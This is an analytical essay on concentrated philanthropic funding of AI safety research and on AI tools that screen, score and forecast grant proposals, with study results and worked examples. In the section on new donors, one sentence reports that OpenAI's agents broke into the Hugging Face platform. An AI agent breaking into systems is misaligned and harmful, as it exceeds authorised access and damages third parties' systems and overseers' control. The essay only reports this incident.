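McCoy and colleagues give several replies. The foundation spent 42% of its money on delivering care or improving access to existing products. It may have been filling gaps that others had left, and governments are arguably responsible for health systems. A disease's share of research money should also depend on whether scientists have a promising way to attack it. Other funders had similar preferences. The foundation supplied about a fifth of all research funding for neglected diseases, and HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the total from all funders.

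A donor that adds money can make a field more concentrated without reducing anyone else's funding. If malaria research grew from $84 million to $250 million and all the new money went to one approach, that approach would receive about two-thirds of the field's funding even if every older project continued. Whether the other approaches decline depends more on people than on money. Established scientists usually find it hard to change topics, but students choosing a laboratory can go where the jobs are, and the field has a limited number of reviewers.

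### One main funder in AI safety

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, supported late-stage trials of a second malaria vaccine, R21, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It researches and recommends grants, mostly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists were interested in it.

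By early 2025 this one source supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it, which Benjamin Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, called "an extreme degree of centralisation". The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in summer 2026, gives more recent figures:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
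|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| *Coefficient's share of the total* | *72%* | *56%* |

The shares are rough because several entries are guesses, two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2026, and some money is counted twice when funders give to each other. The table also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety research.

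Coefficient's influence has spread in much the same ways as the Gates Foundation's, and its early grants show how little money this can take in a new field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a Stanford student side project that became the training programme MATS. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now trains about 100 people at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, some at the largest AI companies and in government institutes.

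Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists many other grants of this kind. The organisation has supported introductory courses, data on AI progress from the research group Epoch AI, and policy research at RAND. It also paid for Cybench, which developers and government institutes use to test models' hacking ability before release. A newcomer could take a funded course, train at MATS and join a funded laboratory that measures risk with a funded test, without anyone at Coefficient telling them what to study.

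Critics worry most about what such a funder leaves out. Todd reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement that took up AI risk early. Coefficient acknowledges that some conservative groups doing useful policy work may not suit Good Ventures. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *lukeprog's quick takes* accepted that donors may decline work that conflicts with their values, but argued that a funder this important to a field should say openly which niches it will not support, so that others can fund them. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, but notes that AI safety has more rival funders than some of Coefficient's other causes.

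Coefficient agrees with much of this. It says that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of the funding, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that work. Coefficient then raised its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Many of its main grantees now want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source.

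In the March 2026 letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned against being a "strategic funder" that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Two months later, staff explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the AI teams had closed an open call for proposals to spend more time creating their own projects, which they do by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping to start the organisation. They said many important gaps had attracted no good applications, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists examples such as policy work in neglected countries. This approach may well fill the gaps that staff can see, but it does less for ideas that nobody at Coefficient has had, and closing the call removed one way for outsiders to propose them.

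A shortage of staff time also limits funding. One commenter on the bottleneck post named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that an organisation the staff think well of can still be short of money for several reasons: it may be looking for other donors, its next project may fall below Coefficient's threshold, or it may be in a queue that nobody has time to clear. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an organisation is in the queue or has been turned down.

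### New donors with a shared source of wealth

Coefficient's share is falling because of money from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists AI resilience among its three initial programmes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and has put 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued that stake at about $74 billion on 23 November. If the fund gave 1% of this to AI safety each year, the $740 million would exceed the 2025 total in the table. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for its grants.

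Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company will more than match, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing, Anthropic describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money.

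These donors could make the field less dependent on a single organisation's judgement. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Berger does not expect Coefficient to have an "overwhelmingly dominant role". It also quotes the head of an animal welfare charity as saying that effective altruists, whose movement supplied many early AI safety donors, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this painfully in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer, collapsed.

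But much of the new wealth depends on the share prices of two competing AI companies. Even the older money is connected to AI, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though the couple have moved that stake into a non-profit. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out the problem this creates for groups that scrutinise AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If groups like Redwood come to rely on donors with AI shares, a damaging finding could reduce the wealth that pays for the next investigation. The new donors have made too few grants to tell whether this will affect what they fund.

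### How far the comparison with AI selection goes

An AI safety group that gets 80% of its budget from Coefficient has few other funders to turn to if Coefficient rejects its proposal, even if the rejection was a mistake. Researchers would face the same problem if their main funder began assessing proposals with a model that undervalued their work. Applying elsewhere would help little if other funders used the same model, even if their budgets and staff were separate.

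Applicants also guess what a funder wants. A conservative think tank that hears that it is a poor fit for Good Ventures may never apply, and a malaria researcher can see that a project on blocking transmission suits an eradication campaign. Scientists could make similar guesses about an AI system that scores proposals, and the funder's records would again omit the proposals that scientists decided not to write.

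The comparison is weaker on money, because the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures brought new funds to neglected subjects. Their fields could gain even from a lopsided set of grants. An AI tool at a public agency usually divides an existing budget, apart from any savings on administration. Every project it moves up the list pushes another one down, so any benefit has to come mainly from better or faster choices.

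Donors are also easier to hold to account for their preferences. Kochi knew which donor he was criticising, and McCoy and colleagues could count the grants and compare them with the reasons Bill Gates gave in public. An AI model may score proposals on a topic higher because of patterns in its training data that nobody at the funder chose or knows about, and the model's supplier may not know about them either. The funder's staff could therefore be unable to explain why proposals on one subject score badly.

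This difference has limits, since donors are often less open than they could be. McCoy and colleagues found that a few grants had disappeared from the Gates Foundation's website during their study, and they never learned how the foundation chose between proposals. A model is easier to test in one respect, because a funder can submit the same proposal many times, changing only the topic or the applicant's university, and measure how the score changes. No donor would agree to review a proposal that many times. Outsiders learn from such a test only if the funder runs it and publishes the results.

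## How AI screens and scores proposals, compared with human reviewers

The "la Caixa" Foundation, one of southern Europe's largest charities, has used AI to help reject research proposals since 2023. Researchers have also used LLMs to score proposals that people had already judged. Both kinds of evidence compare AI with human reviewers, who often disagree with one another and only weakly predict the results of research.

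### The screening system at "la Caixa"

The foundation's health programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year from Spain and Portugal and funds about one in 15 to 20. Outside experts score each eligible proposal from 1 to 8, about 80 applicants go on to interviews, and panels pick the winners. The AI screens proposals before the expert review. The fullest account is Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, written by foundation staff and the system's suppliers.

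The system learns from the scientific text of past proposals and the scores that experts gave them. The foundation leaves out personal details and anything about the team's background. For the 2023 round, it sorted the old proposals into a top class with scores above 6.19, a bottom class with scores below 5.54 and a narrow middle class. A model learns to predict a proposal's class from its text. It uses statistical similarities to proposals that earlier reviewers scored high or low, and has no criteria for good science.

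Three models make this guess separately. Two are small language models trained on biomedical text, BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA. The third is BioLinkBERT with extra trainable parts. They can sort text into classes but, unlike a chatbot, cannot write a review. The system flags a proposal only if all three put it in the bottom class.

This rule gives less protection than three independent opinions would. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, at least one model flagged 216, at least two flagged 160, and all three flagged 116. Each model therefore flagged 164 on average, or 30%. Three unrelated models with that rate would all flag about 15 proposals (546 × 0.3³). Much of the extra agreement probably comes from proposals that did resemble low scorers. Some may come from shared errors, since two of the models are built on the same base model and all three learned from the same scores.

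Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to expert review as usual. The readers know that the algorithm flagged the proposal, and at a workshop after the trial some worried that this would bias them toward rejection. The foundation replied that readers who did not know would have to read each proposal as thoroughly as in a full review. It also tells readers that rejecting a good proposal is a worse mistake than letting a poor one through.

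The table adds figures for 2025 from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a report in *Nature*.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by AI | Reinstated by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

People overturned more than a third of the flags in both live rounds, so their check affects which proposals stay in the competition. The flags also give some indication of how experts will score a proposal. In the 2022 shadow trial, the system ran alongside the normal process without affecting decisions, and every flagged proposal still got a full review. None of the 30 reinstated proposals reached the interviews, whereas about four would have if they had been average.

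One of the 86 proposals that the system would have rejected won a grant, although two people had confirmed its removal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that it differed greatly from the programme's usual winners and that the experts who later reviewed it were divided, because some thought its impact would be too local. The people checking the flagged proposals also rejected one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in. That project also won a grant and was unlike the usual winners. The models and the people checking them may therefore both misjudge unusual projects, which are the ones that most need a human check.

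At the programme's normal success rate of 5%, 86 average proposals would have produced about four winners. The single winner suggests that the proposals the system rejects are weaker than average, but one is a small number on which to base an error rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to just over 6%, which includes the normal success rate.

The live system no longer provides this comparison, because experts don't score the proposals it rejects. In 2025, it rejected 76 proposals. Experts reviewed the remaining 638, and the foundation funded 34 of them, or 5.3%. If the rejected proposals had been as strong on average as the reviewed ones, about four would have won awards (76 × 0.053). If the trial's error rate still held, about one would have. The foundation's records can't show which estimate is closer.

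The screening saved a modest amount of reviewing. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, each proposal normally needs three expert reviewers, so rejecting 76 proposals avoided 228 reviews, but people had to do 244 shorter readings of flagged proposals. Many workshop participants doubted that this was worth it for a programme of this size. The foundation replied that any reduction helps its reviewers and that a larger funder could save more.

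The foundation can partly explain a flag. It runs the models on each section of a proposal separately, then on the full text with one section left out, to see how the predicted chance of a low score changes. In one example, the prediction improved when the section on ethical and social issues was left out. This identifies the section that matters but doesn't tell an applicant what was wrong with it. The foundation plans a project to make the algorithm easier to explain, and also plans to give the public access to it (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025, *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*).

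### How closely LLM scores match reviewers' scores

The "la Caixa" models needed several years of scores from one stable programme. An LLM can score a proposal from written instructions alone, so many more funders could use one. A British funder has already rejected proposals through "AI triage", according to a *Science* headline. The headline is listed on the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, the web page of a project that tests how accurate such scores are.

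That project's main result so far comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models 2,267 applications from four UKRI calls in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were small enough to run on a secure system that UKRI had cut off from the internet. These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

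Gemma 3 27B, made by Google, was the best of the six. Thelwall and colleagues asked it to score each application ten times, with slightly different wording each time, and averaged the results. The scores were too high and too close together to use directly. In one engineering call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the model's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29.

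The comparison therefore used only the order in which the model and the people ranked the applications. It measured agreement by rank correlation (rho), which ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), with 0 meaning the rankings are unrelated.

| Human judges | Model with average human score | Model with one person's score | Two people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
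| Panel members | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The first row could suggest that the model matches reviewers (0.26) better than they match each other (0.24). But an average contains less noise than one person's score, so it is easier to match. If a judge's scores correlate at *r* with those of each reviewer, and the reviewers correlate at *q* with each other, the judge's correlation with the average of *k* reviewers is roughly:

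*r* ÷ √((1 + (*k* − 1)*q*) ÷ *k*)

With three reviewers and *q* = 0.24, the model's 0.19 becomes about 0.27, close to the observed figure, and a human reviewer's 0.24 becomes 0.34. Compared on the same basis, the model is somewhat worse than one more human reviewer.

The gap with panel members looks larger, but they did not judge independently. UKRI showed them the reviewers' scores and comments first, which would make their own scores more alike. The model received neither the scores nor the comments, and it received only two sections of each application, which set out the project's vision and approach.

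Someone who used the model's scores to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average score 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two individual reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24 would agree with each other on roughly 58% of pairs.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that such scores might help a funder find its weakest applications. Suppose a funder used them to drop 100 out of 1,000. If the model's and reviewers' scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.26, the dropped applications would include about 20 of the reviewers' 100 lowest-rated and three or four of their 100 highest-rated. A random draw would include about ten of each, so the model does better than chance, but it would still reject some of the highest-rated applications unless people checked its choices.

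Gemma did about as well on much older proposals. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested six models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Gemma's scores correlated with the average expert score at 0.24 when it read the full proposals and 0.33 when it read only the titles and summaries. The sample is too small to show that summaries work better, but since Gemma did no worse without the research plan, it was probably not evaluating the plan. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". When two expert panels scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, though there were only 26 such proposals.

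Stronger models have produced higher agreement with human reviewers on at least one specialised task. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank requests for time on three neutron-beam instruments at a US national laboratory. The model compared every pair of proposals in a round, and a statistical method turned the wins and losses into a ranking. The correlation between this ranking and the human one ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically near 0.6. The team used the model's results to order proposals that had the same human score, which accounts for part of this agreement.

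The team estimates that ranking 40 proposals this way takes 780 comparisons and costs about $3.60, while a single human review costs about $55. At that price, even a small gain in accuracy could be worth having if people still made the decisions.

Agreement was lower in a much larger study of research ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected usable ratings from 5,259 scientists on hypotheses that LLMs had generated from the scientists' own papers. Three LLMs, one of which could search the web, then rated the hypotheses on the same scales. No LLM's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale.

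Bao and colleagues also trained a fairly small open-weight model to predict which hypotheses scientists preferred. It matched their preferences more closely than the strongest existing AI judges did, and more closely than reviewers matched one another. Even small models can therefore do better than the low correlations in the other tests suggest. A funder with thousands of past reviews could probably train a model to match its own reviewers more closely than Gemma did.

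### Which mistakes LLMs make

An average correlation does not show which proposals a model gets wrong. In screening, the most serious error is excluding a proposal that reviewers would have wanted to see, because nobody looks at it again, whereas reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes the screen.

Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, counted these errors for 959 proposals to an Indian government programme. An LLM, which they do not name, assessed whether each proposal's objectives fitted the call. It excluded 175 of the 323 proposals that a committee had selected for peer review. A much simpler method, using keyword lists that people had written for the programme, excluded 68 of them.

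The keyword method let through more proposals than the LLM filter (370 compared with 244). But the committee had also chosen a larger share of those proposals (69% compared with 61%), so leniency does not explain the keyword method's whole advantage. Some of the LLM filter's 175 errors may have come from fixed rules the team added to exclude proposals containing certain phrases, rather than from the LLM itself. The study is good evidence that a cautious LLM filter can do great damage, but weaker evidence about how a better-designed one would perform.

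LLMs can also miss faults that a careful reader would notice. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted 42 kinds of flaw in material from six British computer science applications. For example, they inflated budgets, removed key staff, compressed timetables and deleted explanations of abbreviations. They checked whether reviews written by a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, criticised the planted flaws.

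The reviews caught 21% of the planted flaws. They caught the most, 41%, when the team had rewritten the funder's call so that the proposal no longer fitted it. They caught only 6% of the flaws that made a proposal unclear, the lowest rate, and no review noticed when an abbreviation had not been explained. Thorne and colleagues think LLMs fill such gaps from context. Overlooking them would be a serious weakness in a reviewer, since experienced human reviewers had listed unexplained terms among their main complaints. The team did not measure how many of the planted flaws people would catch.

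The model caught 29% of the flaws when it reviewed an application section by section, and 17% when it read everything at once. A "council" of five simulated reviewers with different personalities also caught 17%, despite costing much more. Reviewing by section also produced more consistent scores. About half of the variation in those scores reflected differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% when the model read everything at once. The rest was random variation between repeated runs of the same review.

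LLM judges also tend to be generous. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists gave weak hypotheses very low ratings, while the LLMs rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. Two of the models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than those written by the papers' own authors (7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale).

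A similar preference appeared in proposals people wrote with AI's help. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), student teams wrote 70 one-page proposals, about half with AI assistance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores, while human reviewers saw almost no difference. The two groups of teams had worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so the model's higher scores may have been due to the questions rather than the AI-assisted writing. If they were due to the writing, funders that use such a model would give applicants a reason to use AI too.

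Some of the highest agreement between AI and human scores comes from reviewers who had already seen the AI's assessment. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested an LLM system on 35 applications to a foundation that supports nonprofit projects, not research. The system's scores correlated at 0.41 with those from the original competition. When the foundation's reviewers scored the applications again after reading the system's draft, the correlation was 0.61. The first correlation is for whole applications and the second is for single criteria, so the increase does not measure the draft's influence exactly. But a funder should not treat the second figure as independent evidence of accuracy, because the draft may have changed the reviewers' minds.

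### How reliable human reviewers are

The best-known test of agreement between grant reviewers found less agreement than any of the LLM scoring studies. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH panels in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 real cancer research applications. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a number, so two people could list similar faults and give different scores.

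However, all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding. Reviewers may disagree about which of several good applications is best and still agree on which ones are poor. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee showed in 2021 that a study limited to the best applications can find almost no agreement even if reviewers agree moderately well across the full range of applications.

Studies with a wider range of applications do find some agreement between reviewers. According to Sandström and Thelwall, correlations at large American and European funders are often 0.2 to 0.4. Thelwall and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 0.2 for about 4,000 British social science proposals.

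The results at "la Caixa" fit the same pattern. In 2020, finalists moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the outside experts' ranking and the interview panel's. Shuffling 12 finalists at random would move each by an average of 3.97 places. Among the strongest proposals, the experts' scores were almost no help in predicting who would win, yet the foundation trains its AI on those scores. That problem matters less for screening, which only has to find the weakest proposals.

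Reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed this in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), using the Swedish fellowship competition that Sandström and Thelwall later tested LLMs on. Wennerås and Wold obtained the reviewers' scores through Sweden's public records law and compared them with each applicant's publications. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score for scientific competence. Applicants with ties to a committee member also scored higher, even though that member took no part in scoring them.

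That was a single competition with 114 applicants, and later evidence is more mixed. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten studied 2004 applications to the same Swedish council and found that ties to a reviewer still helped, but women scored about 10% higher than comparable men. In Canada, Holly Witteman and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of health research competition. Women's success rate was 0.9 percentage points below men's when reviewers focused on the proposed science, and 4.0 points below when they focused on the scientist. This supports "la Caixa"'s choice to train its models only on the scientific text, although that text can still reflect the applicant's seniority or first language.

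The bias against novelty may be the human bias that matters most for the research portfolio. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl tested for it in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 150 proposals at a leading US medical school to 142 expert reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairings. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature.

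Highly novel proposals received lower scores. So did proposals close to a reviewer's own field, perhaps because experts notice more faults in work they know well. Reviewers were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that novel proposals simply went to harsher ones. A model trained to imitate human scores would therefore probably learn to mark down novelty. The experiment did not show that the reviewers were wrong to do so, since an untried combination of ideas may also be more likely to fail.

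The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which covered more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The relationship held after they accounted for the investigator's past publications, earlier grants and institution, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposal itself.

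In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data for grants that had scored in the best 20% and found that scores were poor at predicting which of these projects would be most productive. The two findings are compatible because reviewers can tell strong applications from mediocre ones but can hardly rank the strong ones. When money is short, most funding decisions are choices between strong applications.

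### Why agreement with reviewers does not establish merit

Most of the accuracy tests treat human scores as the correct answers. In the Swedish data, those scores are known to favour men, so a model that matched them perfectly would have achieved the best possible result while reproducing the bias. Sandström and Thelwall removed applicants' personal details, which makes it harder for a model to learn such a bias but also lowers the agreement it can reach with the reviewers.

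A reviewer's score can be thought of as a sum:

score = merit + preferences shared by reviewers + one person's errors

Averaging scores from many reviewers reduces the effect of individual differences between them, but not the effect of merit or of preferences the reviewers share. A model's scores can therefore agree with the average because they track merit, because they reflect those shared preferences, or both, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because either the model or the reviewers could be wrong.

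In Bao and colleagues' study, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended much more on how probable they thought it was (a coefficient of 0.31) than on how novel it was (0.12). The scientists were saying what they would work on themselves, not what a funder should support. But if grant reviewers have similar preferences, a model trained on their choices would predict those choices more accurately by favouring safe ideas.

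Asking the same LLM many times reduces the random variation that Thorne and colleagues found, but any consistent preference remains. Adding human reviewers with different backgrounds can dilute a preference that only some of them hold. Adding different LLMs may help less than it seems, because in the Swedish study the models agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts (0.22).

Another way to judge a model is by the results of the research, such as publications, patents or treatments. Ding and colleagues tried this at the neutron facility. Neither the human ranking nor the LLM's clearly separated projects that led to many papers from those that led to none, and the team found no significant difference between the two rankings. However, they could include only accepted proposals, so they had no results for proposals that the LLM ranked highly and people rejected.

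Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. A standard example is bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. In research funding, a funder can eventually see that a project it accepted achieved little, but it usually can't see that it was wrong to reject a project unless another funder pays for the work. Li and Agha's results have the same limit, since NIH scores might predict outcomes more or less well among the applications that NIH turned down.

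Even complete data on outcomes would be hard to interpret, because a project can fail even if funding it was the right decision. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a promising vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

The shadow trial at "la Caixa" avoided part of the problem. Because every proposal still went through the normal process, the foundation could see that the AI would have rejected one future winner. It could not tell whether any of the other 85 would have produced good research, because it did not fund them. To find out, a funder would have to support some projects that both its model and its reviewers had rejected.

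The live system gives the foundation even less information. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, it counts each rejection as a "win" because the AI and two experts all agreed on it, so even a wrong rejection counts as a success. The foundation also plans to retrain the models every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that proposals rejected at the AI stage should then count as examples of the bottom class, even though no expert has scored them. Rejecting a good but unusual proposal one year could therefore train the system to reject similar ones the next.

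## How forecasts of impact steer a whole portfolio

A model that imitates reviewers can only be as good as their opinions. Some funders and researchers have instead tried to predict the results of research and use those predictions to decide what to fund. In most of these systems, the builders choose an outcome they can measure, such as citations, patents or commercial promise. They train a model on past research whose outcome they know, use it to score new work, and fund the work that scores highest. The choice of outcome affects the whole portfolio because the model scores every project on it.

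### A search for climate research that could be sold

In March 2025, Joanna Sadler, an organic chemist at the University of Edinburgh, received an unexpected email offering £35,000. She engineers bacteria that turn disposable cutlery into acetone, an industrial solvent. A team at Imperial College London had found her research with an AI tool that searches for climate-related work close to commercial use, *Science* reported in *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*.

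The tool, ALMa, is part of a trial programme backed by the Quadrature Climate Foundation. The programme aims to find academic research that could become climate solutions with the right support, according to the Grantham Institute's *From the lab to zero emissions* (2025). *Towards unearthing neglected climate innovations from scientific literature using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated abstracts on seven dimensions, including climate benefit and readiness for use. The team later ran smaller models first so that it could change its criteria without rerunning an LLM on every paper.

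The pilot described in *Unearthing the soul of climate innovation* (Quilodrán-Casas, 2025) looked for new catalysts that could help the chemical industry stop using fossil raw materials. The team collected examples of good research, partly from the impact case studies that British universities submit to a national assessment, and added about 3,000 other abstracts. Team members labelled some abstracts by hand, and an LLM labelled the rest, as original technical solutions, irrelevant work, or background material such as reviews. A classifier trained on these labels then sorted about 7,000 abstracts from 13 British universities and predicted whether a patent had cited each paper.

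An LLM answered a fixed set of questions about the papers that passed, such as whether British industry could use the research, and a formula turned the answers into a ranking. Chris Waite, a member of the team, also reviewed papers by hand. The tool and Waite each picked 160 papers. The 83 papers on both lists became the shortlist, and the 154 that only one of them had picked were dropped. The team then emailed 50 of the shortlisted researchers, excluding the most senior professors. Experts assessed the resulting applications, and three teams each received £35,000 and five months of support.

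Authors of the other papers never learned that anyone had considered them. A rejected applicant at least knows to try another funder.

ALMa may still have widened access to funding. *Lessons learned* (Alhadeff and Waite, 2026) reports that it found many researchers based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London who had never tried to commercialise their work. An open call would probably have missed some of them. All three teams also shifted their projects towards market needs during the programme, as the organisers wanted, so the programme changed the research as well as selecting it. With three teams and no comparison group, the pilot can't show whether ALMa chose better projects than another method would have.

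A study of how much methane escapes from thawing permafrost would score badly on ALMa's criteria, however important it was, because it offers no technology to sell. Those criteria are reasonable for a small programme with a commercial aim, but if a national funder used them for its whole climate budget, much of climate science would lose its funding.

### DELPHI's early warnings

DELPHI, an earlier system from the MIT Media Lab, tried to predict scientific influence. In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, Weis and Jacobson (2021) measured a paper's impact by how central it became in the network of scientific publications, adjusted for its age. They defined high impact as the top 5% of papers, which accounted for over 35% of the total impact on this measure. Users could choose a different definition.

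DELPHI looked for early signs of impact in how the network around a paper changed. In the demonstration that Weis and Jacobson released with their code, it used data from the first two years after publication to forecast a paper's impact in years three to five. DELPHI can't assess a proposal, because it needs a published paper and other scientists' first reactions to it. Jacobson told the MIT Media Lab that research needs many attempts and a way to "quickly double down on the best of those ideas".

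Weis and Jacobson tested DELPHI on older papers whose importance was already clear. MIT News reported that it identified every pioneering paper on an experts' list of key biotechnologies, in some cases within a year of publication. This is good evidence that the system rarely misses a famous success, but it doesn't show how often the system flags papers that turn out to be unimportant. If a field publishes 20,000 papers a year and a system flags the top 5%, the 1,000 flagged papers could include all ten of the year's most important ones and 990 that a funder would regret supporting.

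The data came from only 42 life-science journals, so the results may not carry over to fields with different publishing habits. Weis and Jacobson criticise citation-based metrics as imperfect, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Their measure draws on more of the network than a simple citation count does, but it still rewards attention from other scientists.

If a funder acts on forecasts of impact, extra money for a flagged paper would lead to more follow-up research, which would make the paper more central. The forecast would then look accurate even if other papers would have done just as well with the same support.

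### How the time horizon changes the ranking

A forecast that stops at year five may miss unusual research, because scientists often take longer to recognise it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed citations to 661,643 articles published in 2001. They measured an article's novelty by the pairs of journals in its reference list. A pair was new if no article since 1980 had cited both journals together, and it counted for more if the two journals had little in common:

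novelty = sum of (1 − similarity of the two journals) over all new pairs

The similarity between two journals runs from 0 to 1 and depends on which other journals each tends to appear alongside. About 89% of articles had no new journal pairs and scored zero for novelty. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% of articles in each field highly novel.

A 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on a new way to image brain tissue illustrates the measure. A microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, a blade shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope scans the next layer. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in the paper's references were new, which gave it a novelty score of 5.79 and put it in the top 1% of its field. It did not enter the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

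Wang and colleagues found that, over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than conventional ones of reaching the top 1% by citations, which raises the chance from 1% to about 1.6%. But when citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to reach the top 1%. Moderately novel papers did worse than conventional ones over periods shorter than five years and had a clear advantage only after nine.

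Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle. The study may understate this risk because it counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within the next three years, which excludes some ideas that nobody took up.

A forecast's time horizon can reverse the ranking of two projects. In a made-up example, project A extends a familiar line of work, and project B tries something unusual.

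| Citations | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Each year, years 1–3 | 12 | 2 |
| Each year, years 4–5 | 12 | 12 |
| Each year, years 6–15 | 3 | 12 |
| *Total after 3 years* | *36* | *6* |
| *Total after 15 years* | *90* | *150* |

B overtakes A only in year nine, so a model that correctly predicted three-year citations would choose A, and one that did the same for fifteen-year citations would choose B.

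Suppose B has only an even chance of working and stays at its first 6 citations if it fails. Its expected total after 15 years falls to 78, so A comes first again. If the funder instead ranks the projects by their chance of passing 120 citations, B comes first, because A has no chance of doing so. A funder therefore has to decide how much it values rare successes as well as how long it is willing to wait.

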